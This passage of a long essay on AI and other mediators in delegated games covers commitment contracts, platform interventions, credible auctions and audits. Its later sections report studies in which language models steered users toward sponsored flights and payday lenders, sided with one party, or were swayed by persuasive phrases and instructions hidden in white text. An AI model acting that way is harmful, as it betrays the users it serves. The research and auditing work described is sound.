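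A rule that achieves this replaces each person's position with their group's median, then takes the median of the results. A's mediator can no longer gain by exaggerating, but the rule still chooses 0 in the example. With large groups it can do much worse. If just over half the groups each have just over half their members at 0, and everyone else is at 1, the rule can choose 0 when little more than a quarter of all the people are there. The total distance is then almost three times the minimum. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio lower than three. Picking at random from the middle half of the adjusted positions reduces the ratio to two, which is also the best possible.

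The loss grows exponentially with the number of layers of mediators. If groups of mediators had mediators of their own, little more than an eighth of the people could decide the outcome. The people in this model also cannot switch to another mediator or report to the central system themselves, so they have no outside option when their group's mediator serves them badly.

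## Strategic moves made before the mediator acts

A principal can influence a mediator without misreporting its preferences. Before the mediator acts, each principal may choose who represents it and which tools that representative has. Some can also change which options exist, or vote on the mediator's rule. These choices form an earlier game, which can leave everyone worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

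### Sending a representative with different aims

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a principal can gain by handing a decision to someone whose motives differ from its own. An extortionist who would hesitate to hurt anyone can make a threat believable by sending a sadist to collect the money. Kalai and colleagues describe an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the principal to a course of action.

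*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applied this idea to competing firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 15 minus the total number of units they sell. Each owner can tell their manager to maximise either profit alone or profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. The table shows the firms' profits before they pay their managers.

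| | Profit only | Profit plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit only** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Profit plus bonus** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

If neither manager has a bonus, each firm makes 5 units and the price is 5. If only the first manager has one, the first firm makes 7 units. The second manager expects this and cuts production to 4, so the price is 4 and the first firm earns a profit of 28 while the second earns 16. Offering the bonus is better for each owner whatever the other does. When both offer it, each firm makes 6 units and the price falls to 3, which benefits customers but leaves each owner with 18 instead of 25.

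The distortion reverses when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then reward managers for less than the full profit from an extra sale, which makes managers less eager to undercut the other firm.

A representative with different aims is useful only if the other side knows about the contract. In the example, the first owner gains because the second manager responds to the bonus by making only 4 units. But once the second firm has settled on 4 units, the first owner would rather make 5.5 units than 7, because the profit would be 30.25 instead of 28. An owner whose contract was secret would therefore cancel the bonus, so the other firm would have no reason to believe in it. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts do not work as commitments when everyone knows that an ordinary contract could align the agent with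 its principal and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz also shows exceptions where these conditions do not hold.

Even a public contract with an agent may not give the principal an advantage if everyone can keep talking. *Commitments with Third Parties* considers a principal who signs an irrevocable contract with an agent and then bargains freely with both the agent and the opponent. The principal can never do better this way than by bargaining alone. It benefits only if it can stop communicating with its agent or keep the agent from communicating with the opponent. Experiments on delegation to software are consistent with this. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegating to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment because people cannot change course during the game or react emotionally to what others do.

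Public contracts can also produce cooperation. *Observable Contracts* (1991) shows that when everyone knows the contracts, any efficient outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. The two firms could then restrict their total output to 7.5 units and earn about 28.1 each. Separate representatives can thus reproduce the collusion that a shared mediator makes possible, again raising prices for customers.

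### Choosing which AI agent to deploy

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study the same kind of contest between principals who deploy AI agents. Each principal chooses a model, a prompt, tools and training methods, and how well its agent performs depends on what the others choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat these choices as a game and argue that mediators should intervene in it as well as in what the agents do afterwards.

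In their main example, two principals use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can deploy a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second principal can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Principal i's payoff is

uᵢ = αᵢS − cᵢ

where S is the surplus that the contract creates, αᵢ is the share that i's agent wins and cᵢ is the cost of that agent. In the table, the first principal chooses the column and the second chooses the row. The first number in each cell is the first principal's payoff.

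| Second principal's choice | First chooses strong | First chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first principal always does best with the cheap model, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. The only equilibrium therefore gives each principal 3.90, although they would get 3.91 and 4.23 respectively if both used strong models without the tool.

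The tool mainly helps the second principal take a larger share of the surplus. When both models are cheap, the tool costs 0.91 and raises the surplus only from 10 to 10.24, but it increases the second principal's share from 45% to 53%. After this cost, the second principal gains 0.05 and the first loses 0.72.

A platform that hosts the negotiation could ban the tool. Both principals would then use cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second principal would get slightly less than without the ban, so it would reject the ban if it had a choice. The ban also wouldn't lead both principals to use strong models, because the first would still gain by switching to the cheap one.

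Both principals could do better by letting a shared mediator with a mild threat choose their agents. The mediator deploys two cheap models without the tool 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it gives the first principal a strong model and the second a cheap one without the tool. The first principal gets 4.50 on average and the second gets 3.95. If either stays out, the mediator deploys the other's agent from the original equilibrium and the outsider gets at most 3.90, so both have a reason to join. Their total payoff is almost as high as under the ban.

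A platform can also use promises that it never has to keep, as in Tennenholtz's example with two servers. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two principals must each choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. The principals get 5 and 3 if both choose ordinary language, and 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format. If their choices differ, the agents cannot communicate properly and each principal gets −2. The principals may fail to coordinate, and in the equilibrium where both randomise, their total payoff averages only 1.83, compared with 8 when their choices match.

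The platform can promise a payment worth 8 to any principal who chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language is then each principal's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing. But the platform could have made the same promise for the structured format, so its choice of format determines which principal gets 5 and which gets 3. If it instead picks a format by coin toss and recommends it to both, each principal gets 4 on average and has no reason to ignore the recommendation.

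### A case study with thirteen language models

Madmon and Tennenholtz tested two kinds of intervention using data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain, trade and try to persuade each other. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and Alice's model makes the first offer. The payoff for each pair of models is an average over dozens of versions of the bargaining game, which differ in, for example, the number of rounds and the cost of delay.

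Without intervention, the game has a single equilibrium. Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gets about 0.047, while Bob picks the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets about 0.026, for a total of 0.073.

The first intervention restricts both principals to Google's Gemini models, as a platform might if it offered only one company's models. This raised the total by about 11%, but only when the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the game had another equilibrium in which both principals chose it and the total was lower than in the unrestricted game.

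The second intervention leaves all 13 models available. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a published distribution and recommends one to each principal. It may also offer them vouchers, such as discounts or computing credits, that are valid only if both follow their recommendations. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated the best distribution and vouchers with linear programming, a method for maximising a total subject to constraints. The constraints ensure that neither principal can gain by ignoring its recommendation.

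The best scheme recommends one particular pair of models about 65% of the time and divides the rest among four others. It raises the total payoff to 0.0952, almost 30% more than without intervention. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, or about 10% of the original total, and nearly all of that goes to Alice. If the vouchers count purely as a cost, the improvement falls to about 20%.

These figures come from payoff calculations. No real principals chose between models or received vouchers, and all 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025. The platform in the calculations also has the payoffs for every pair of models, which would be hard to keep up to date as companies release new ones.

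### Objections to intervention

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets for AI agents may correct themselves, and that a mediator could discourage experiments or provoke new forms of strategic behaviour. They reply that mediation is not always necessary, and that researchers should develop ways to tell when it is. Warning signs might include large differences between principals in information, power or computing ability. They also want mediators to explain their decisions, so that the people affected can judge them.

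This reply is more a research programme than an answer, because a platform has to decide before such methods exist. The problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash shows how much a mistake can matter, even when a platform has complete data on 13 models.

Another objection is that intervention can hurt someone who was doing well without it. It may also affect outsiders, such as a company that sells a tool the mediator discourages. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that designers require every principal to be at least as well off as before, or give extra weight to large individual losses. Tool providers and others who are significantly affected can be included as players in the model. Requiring that no principal be worse off would rule out their own ban on the price tool unless the second principal received at least 0.05 in compensation, which the first principal could easily provide from the 0.72 it gains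 from the ban.

### A new model that nobody uses

Bans and rule changes can themselves be manipulated. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe a "poisoned apple effect", in which one side benefits from the release of a new model because a regulator changes the rules in response, even though nobody uses the model under the new rules.

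They also used GLEE, which contains about 80,000 simulated games between the same 13 models. Alice and Bob each choose a model, and a regulator chooses the rules under which the models interact. In the bargaining games there are eight sets of rules. These determine whether both sides have the same information, whether they can send messages with their offers, and whether the number of rounds is limited. For each set of rules, Shapira and colleagues estimated the payoffs for every pair of models and calculated the equilibria. The regulator then picks the rules with the best equilibrium outcome by its own measure. For a regulator that wants fair bargains, the measure is

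fairness = 1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

where p is the share of the surplus that one side receives. An equal split scores 1, and a split in which one side takes everything scores 0.

In one example, Alice and Bob start with four models. A regulator picks rules under which the sides have private information and can send messages and bargain for any number of rounds. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both sides can use.

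| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After it, under the old rules** | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After it, under the new rules** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give both sides the same information and forbid messages. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice's payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.52 and Bob's falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

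The new rules had also scored 0.990 before the release, so the new model changed the comparison only by making the old rules less fair. Once Alice has released the model, Bob is better off under the new rules, since he would get only 0.40 under the old ones. The regulator is therefore right to change the rules, and Alice profits because she can predict that it will.

Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 comparisons, each between a set of models and the same set with one model added. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither side used the new model. After 43% to 53% of releases, the previously best rules were no longer the best.

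In the example, the regulator could have restored the original outcome by banning Gemini 1.5 Pro. But across all comparisons, allowing the regulator to ban one model made the poisoned apple effect more common. When the regulator wanted fairness, the effect's share of bargaining cases in which one side gained and the other lost rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. When the regulator wanted the highest total payoff, the effect's share in persuasion games rose from 18.3% to 35.7%.

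One reason is that a regulator with a single ban may already be using it on another model when the new one arrives. The regulator may also score better by banning a different model and changing the rules than by banning the new one. The effect becomes less common once the regulator can ban enough models, because fewer unused models are left to influence its choice.

These results show that the effect can arise among models that developers did not design for this purpose, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it in a real market. Shapira and colleagues did not study how developers decide what to release. The regulator in their study also responds to any difference in its score, however small. A real regulator might ignore a fall from 1.000 to 0.976, which would leave Bob with 0.40.

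Options that nobody uses can similarly affect a shared mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma with a punishing action, the threat of that action let a mediator make one principal accept a payoff of 0 instead of 1, although nobody used the action as long as everyone delegated. A principal who expects to benefit from such a threat has a reason to add the action to the game.

### Re-instructing representatives so that nobody loses

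Principals can also use the stage before the game to protect each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies principals who each trust their own representative to play well. By default, each principal tells its representative to do the best it can. A safe Pareto improvement here is a different set of instructions that cannot leave any principal worse off than this default.

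In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
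| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army and yielding is better than either option without an army, whatever the other country does. Both commissions therefore raise armies, and the countries go to war if both also demand the desert.

The countries could agree on a peaceful division if they knew what would happen without an agreement. But if each expects the other to yield, each expects to get 2, so neither would accept a coin toss for the desert, which would give each country 1 on average.

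In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, the countries don't have to agree on who would have won. Each country tells its commission not to raise an army and to treat both demanding the desert as worth −5, the same as war. The commissions then face the same choice between demanding and yielding as they would have with armies, so they should make the same decisions. If one would have demanded and the other yielded, the countries still get 2 and 0. If both would have demanded, they get 1 each instead of −5.

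For example, suppose each commission demands the desert with probability 1/6, as in the symmetric equilibrium. By default, each country gets 0.83 on average. The new instructions replace the 1 in 36 chance of war with an equal chance of a harmless dispute, which raises each country's average to 1. The countries do not need to know these probabilities, because the new instructions are at least as good for both in every case.

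The commissions must treat the harmless dispute as if it were a war. If they used its true value of 1, demanding the desert would always be the better choice. Both countries would then demand it and get 1 each, which is a loss for a country that would have got 2 by default. The same incentive leads drivers in Chicken to declare "dare" to the Pareto Mediator.

### Replacing the shared mediator with conditional instructions

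No third party controls both countries' actions in this arrangement, so the instructions have to protect each country from being exploited by the other. If one country gave up its army unconditionally, the other could raise one and get 5 while the first got −5. Each country therefore tells its commission to follow the peaceful instructions only if the other country has given matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that refuses to give matching instructions can get at most 0, by yielding. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be made an equilibrium this way, as long as the default gives each principal at least its minimax value. The instructions must be public and binding, as in Fershtman and Judd's contracts.

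Sometimes only one principal needs to change its instructions. In the longer journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two robots work on projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second robot can stop guarding. The owner also tells its robot to value the projects as it would have while stealing, so that the change does not affect which project the robots choose.

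The first owner might instead use its commitment power to force the robots onto its favourite project. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this could provoke retaliation, since people in experiments often reject unfair offers even when they would gain by accepting. A safe Pareto improvement gives the other side no reason to retaliate.

These improvements don't resolve the original conflict over shares. If one commission would have won the desert by default, it still wins, whereas a shared mediator could give each country 1. There may also be several safe Pareto improvements that favour different principals, who could then compete over which one to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can avoid this contest by accepting whichever improvement the others propose, if no further safe improvement is possible.

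Finding an improvement can also be difficult. If representatives may use only actions from the original game, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The search is much easier with token games, in which symbolic actions stand for real outcomes or lotteries. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between players made improvements substantially more common and larger.

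### What the guarantee assumes about representatives

The claim of safety depends partly on the assumption that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions from the game does not change what they do. This may be false if representatives can make commitments of their own, delegate again or meet repeatedly. For example, two commissions that could make binding promises might have agreed not to raise armies.

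The other assumption is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. Schelling's work on focal points gives reason to doubt this, because people often use names and context to coordinate. A commission might yield when a demand means sending soldiers but insist when it means sending a politician, even if its instructions assign the same payoffs to both. If this changes who wins the desert, a country could get 0 instead of 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should be part of the game's description, in which case the two games would no longer count as the same.

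If its representative is a computer program, a principal could partly test this assumption by running the program on both versions of the game. But the program would also have to act as if a harmless dispute were as bad as a war, even if it could distinguish the two. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting interests of their own, so they pursue whatever payoffs their instructions specify. A commission that cared about its country's true payoff would demand the desert every time, and the guarantee would fail.

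## When the mediator or its owner has interests of its own

A shared mediator can also have aims that conflict with those of its principals. Its owner may want to earn fees or commissions, or to keep the principals dependent on the mediator, and a language model may favour one party even if its owner wants it to be neutral. Because delegation is voluntary, a principal can refuse a mediator that would leave it worse off than acting alone, but the mediator can still take most of the gains from cooperation.

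### How much a mediator can keep

In the prisoner's dilemma, two principals who both delegate get 2 each, and one who stays out gets 1. If the mediator's owner charges each of them a fee f once both have joined, each keeps 2 − f, so delegating is still better as long as f is below 1. The owner can therefore take almost all of the 1 that each principal gains from cooperating. In the restaurant example, where a diner expects 0.9 from delegating and 0.8 from staying out, the owner could take almost 0.1 from each of the 40 diners.

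Delegating becomes risky if the owner also charges a principal who delegates alone. That principal gets 1 − f, so if the other delegates with probability q, delegating yields 1 + q − f on average. This is better than staying out only if q is greater than f. With a fee of 0.9, a principal would have to be more than 90% sure that the other will delegate.

The right to stay out protects principals less once relying on the mediator has made them worse at acting alone. A firm that delegates its purchasing may dismiss its buyers, and restaurants may stop answering the phone once most bookings come through a platform. Suppose such changes reduce the payoff for staying out from 1 to r. The owner can then take almost 2 − r from each delegator. If r is 0.5, the owner can take almost 1.5 and leave each principal with little more than 0.5, about half what it would have had if the mediator had never existed.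 These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what real users lose.

An owner could bring this about by charging nothing at first. A principal that gets 2 in each of ten free rounds gains 10 compared with acting alone. If it then loses almost 0.5 in every later round, it is worse off overall after just over 20 of those rounds. The principal could keep its skills by acting for itself in one round out of ten. Before fees, this would lower both principals' average payoffs by 0.1 per round, because the mediator defects whenever only one of them delegates.

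A harsh threat immediately lowers the payoff from not delegating. In the version of the game with a punishing action, a principal who stays out while the other delegates gets −4, so the owner could charge almost 6 for an outcome worth 2.

### Cheating that no single participant can detect

An owner who can misstate what other principals have done may be able to profit without charging an open fee. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder in private and can break the rules as long as no single bidder can tell. They call a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules if the other bidders had different preferences. For example, in a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A winner who bid $100 and is charged $99 cannot tell whether anyone bid $99. A mechanism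 is credible if its operator never gains from a safe deviation.

A mediator that handles no money can cheat in this way too. In the earlier office example, three people want 18, 19 and 26 degrees, and the mediator is supposed to choose the median, 19. If its owner prefers 26, it can choose 26. The people who wanted 18 and 19 may each assume that the other two asked for 26 and 27. They would discover the cheating only if they told each other what they had asked for.

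Lotteries are especially easy to rig. The restaurant mediator draws lots for 20 seats among 40 diners, and its owner could secretly reserve four seats for friends in the group. The other 36 diners would then have a 44% chance of a seat instead of 50%. Over ten evenings, each would expect about 4.4 seats instead of 5, a difference that looks like ordinary bad luck. If all the diners pooled their records, they would see that four people had won every time. In an honest draw, any one diner has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten times in a row. The sealed-envelope lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe for two players would prevent this rigging, because no participant can bias it alone.

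Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot have all three properties in this table. Their basic result assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

| Auction | Everyone bids once, in private | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
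| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by misstating another bid. But bidders gain by bidding less than their true values. For honest bidding to be a dominant strategy, the price has to depend on the other bids, and an auctioneer who knows all the bids can then overstate the one that sets the price.

The ascending auction avoids this because the auctioneer never learns how much the winner would have paid. Suppose the bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the second-last bidder drops out at 6. The auctioneer can sell for 6, or invent a rival bid and raise the price to 7. The remaining bidder would accept 7 only three times in four, so the invented bid would bring in 5.25 on average, less than the 6 from selling immediately.

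A mediator that collects full reports before it acts is in the same position as the second-price auctioneer. In the earlier VCG example, the first principal values X at 3 and pays 2, because the second values Y at 2. An owner who kept the payment could claim that the second reported 2.9 and charge the first that amount. A principal who expected this would report less than 3, so the rule would no longer produce truthful reports in practice. The ascending auction suggests that a mediator should ask for information in stages and learn no more than it needs, although this takes longer than collecting one report from each principal.

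*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility to markets where AI agents buy services that share limited computing capacity. In the paper's calculations, an operator that inserted phantom bids raised its revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of expected welfare. This moved money from users to the operator without lowering total welfare. Lovén and colleagues warn that welfare could fall later, because users who expect cheating lose their reason to bid honestly.

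One remedy is to let participants see more than their own messages. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies a channel on which every bidder can send messages to all the others, which stops the auctioneer from giving bidders conflicting accounts. Participants also need to know which bidders are real. When Lovén and colleagues stopped checking bids against a list of registered participants, their verification procedure accepted a phantom bid.

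Their other remedy is to separate the operator from the payments, so that it earns nothing extra when users pay more. This fails if the operator owns any stake, however small, in the business that receives the money. It also does not stop a supplier that earns a share of the payments from understating its capacity.

### Owners with something to sell

An owner can also earn money from third parties. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions suggesting that they favour certain airlines. The models could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who appeared to be well off and 49%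 of those who appeared to be poor.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models and found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9% without the request. The two OpenAI models never recommended it, down from 53%. The problem was worse with a harmful product. When the instructions promoted payday lenders, the open-weight models suggested one to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

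These assistants only made recommendations to one user at a time. Someone who has delegated the booking itself may never see a comparison table before the mediator acts, and a hint in a shared mediator's instructions would affect everyone who delegates to it.

The owner can also steer a decision before the mediator makes it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about features on which the sponsored product is strong. The user answers truthfully, and a recommender with no information about the sponsor follows those answers, yet it may still pick a product the user would like less than another. Anyone who checked only the rule that turns answers into a recommendation would find nothing wrong. The test used synthetic shoppers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

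*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) recommends the standard economic remedies, such as paying for results, when a principal cannot observe what an agent knows or how hard it works. In the paper's example, a mine owner pays a worker a $100 bonus for finding gold. This makes it worthwhile for the worker to try hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

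If a mediator's owner is paid for results, that payment would have to outweigh what sponsors pay. Suppose a sponsored flight costs $1,350, the alternative costs $600 and the airline pays a 10% commission. The owner earns $135 from the expensive flight, so it would need at least 18% of the traveller's $750 saving to prefer the cheaper one. At a 20% commission, it would need 36%. The traveller would also have to know that the cheaper flight existed. Rauba and colleagues are concerned about AI agents that develop their own goals, and paying the owner would not directly change those goals.

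### Unintended bias towards one party

A mediator may take sides even if its owner is neutral. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized language models to take on two opposed roles with equal authority. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of the answers favoured the buyer and 14% favoured the seller. Apparent compromises were often one-sided too. Of those between buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer and only 30% were in the middle.

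Across eight pairs of roles, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when the researchers asked whether the roles were compatible, but stated it openly in only 22% of answers to ordinary tasks. They more often took one side when the instructions blended both sets of traits into one character, and more often answered separately for each role when the instructions named both roles.

One model played both roles, so no real buyer or seller lost anything, and another language model scored the answers. The results still suggest that a mediator can treat two parties unequally even when its instructions give them equal authority. A seller using such a mediator might not notice, because a single unfavourable compromise has an innocent explanation.

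### Winning by argument

A language-model mediator may also favour whichever party presents its case better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so it would have won about half the time if only the merits of the cases had mattered. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

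This would give principals a reason to compete for the best advocate. Suppose two principals dispute something worth 1, and a better advocate costs 0.1 and raises a principal's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If only one principal hires a better advocate, that principal expects 0.6 and the other expects 0.3. The other can raise its expected payoff to 0.4 by hiring one too. So both hire one and expect 0.4 each, less than the 0.5 each would expect if neither did.

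Some persuasion is desirable because a mediator should respond to good reasons. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case improved their results slightly, so content had some effect. The order of the arguments should not matter, but reversing it changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with GPT-5 nano, a small model set to minimal reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument for the opposite result, and in 55% when they also showed it its own earlier decision. A mediator that announces a provisional decision and then receives only the loser's objections could therefore reward whoever complains.

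Parties can also try to manipulate the mediator. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive phrases led language models to give flawed solutions higher scores, and that combining several techniques strengthened the effect. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, warns that applicants could hide instructions to the AI in white text or in a file's metadata.

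A mediator's biases are more valuable to exploit when many people share it. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), an AI system repeats the same biases for everyone who delegates to it, which gives sellers and platforms a single predictable target. For example, a platform could learn by trial and error that it earns more when it lists the highest-bidding sellers first, without knowing that the AI system prefers whichever option comes first.

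### Published rules and outside audits

Principals can use a published rule to decide whether to delegate, and can object if they find it unfair. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters as well as its written instructions, so even if the owner publishes every instruction, principals can't tell from those alone what the model will do in each case.

Publishing how a system works can also help people game it. Bicakci wants to keep the model and scoring guide for grant applications secret, because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of improving their research. The same secrecy about a shared mediator would make it hard for principals to judge whether to delegate to it.

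Outside auditors could look for bias without knowing the right answer to any case. They could submit the same dispute twice with the order of the arguments reversed, as Suttle and Lillis did, or swap the roles of buyer and seller. However, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that external auditors of commercial models typically see only what ordinary users see.

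Auditors may not know which model they are testing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the output of four language models from that of cheaper, compressed versions of the same models. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors therefore need to keep testing with questions that resemble ordinary use.

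Someone other than the owner may interfere with the mediator. Many applications reach language models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to different providers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) explains that a gateway can switch models or alter answers while appearing to work normally. It cites a study of 428 gateways, which found that some inserted malicious code into their responses.

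Even a successful audit leaves the owner's incentives in place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a system's answers does not remove a developer's conflict of interest, because the developer makes every later decision under the same conflict. It proposes that independent reviewers examine how developers train and evaluate their systems, and that developers give written reasons whenever they put engagement ahead of users' interests.

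### Proving which model ran

Parties can use secure hardware to answer the narrower question of which program produced a decision. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its code and settings. In a procedure called remote attestation, an outside party sends the hardware a new random number and receives a report containing that number and the fingerprint, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The outside party then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

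Bicakci proposes using it for grant applications. The system would produce a signed record linking the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model, the scoring guide and the result. An appeal board could then check that the agency had used the approved model and had not altered the score afterwards, and the agency would not have to reveal the model or the scoring guide to applicants. A human panel would still make the final decision.

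A shared mediator could use the same method to rule out some of the safe deviations that Akbarpour and Li describe. The owner could not exaggerate a real participant's bid if the approved program chose the outcome and each principal could confirm that the signed record contained its own report. The owner could still invent a participant, so the principals would also need a reliable list of who had joined.

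None of this shows that the approved program is trustworthy. A model that favours buyers will favour them just as often inside secure hardware, and the attestation will still be valid. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". The fingerprint is useful only if auditors have examined the source code and can rebuild the same program from it. For a language model, they would also have to test how it behaves, because its code reveals little about which party it favours.

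Secure hardware requires users to trust its manufacturer, and the protocol in *zk-Agreements* (2025) explicitly assumes that nobody physically tampers with the device. This is a significant assumption when the owner is the suspect, because owners usually have physical access to their machines. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that a computation followed a given program without relying on secure hardware. Bicakci thinks they still require far too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and, like secure hardware, they would prove only that the model ran correctly.

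### Leaving, and having somewhere to go

The right to withdraw works best against losses that a principal can see. A delegator who pays an open fee of 1.2 for a gain of 1 will leave. A diner whose chance of a good seat has fallen from 50% to 44% probably won't notice, and would be right to stay even after noticing, because delegating would still be worth about 0.89, compared with an outside payoff of 0.8. The right also loses value as the outside payoff falls, and a long commitment delays its use.

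A rival mediator could give principals a better alternative than acting alone, but it may not restrain the first mediator unless they can coordinate a switch. Suppose both principals in the prisoner's dilemma use a mediator that charges 0.9, which leaves each with 1.1, and a rival offers the same service for 0.1. If both switched, each would get 1.9. If only one switches, each mediator has a lone delegator and defects on its behalf. The principal who switched then gets 1 even if the rival charges it nothing, which is less than the 1.1 it got before.

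If the two mediators recognised each other and cooperated, like the flexible lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example, the principals would not have to coordinate, and one who switched alone would get 1.9 straight away. The first mediator's owner has an obvious reason to refuse such cooperation. If it also controls a platform, it may be able to keep rivals out altogether. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that platforms can have good reasons, such as preventing fraud, to restrict automated access, but warns that a complete ban on user-authorised agents may protect the platform from competing intermediaries. Without such competition, an intermediary can control what each side learns about the other. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) models one that suppresses other people's bids and inserts its own.

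Competition on price can also favour a dishonest mediator. One that charges an open fee of 0.1 but secretly takes another 0.5 will look cheaper than an honest one that charges 0.3. Principals can choose well only if they can compare what each mediator delivers as well as what it charges.

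## Experiments with language models and people who may delegate

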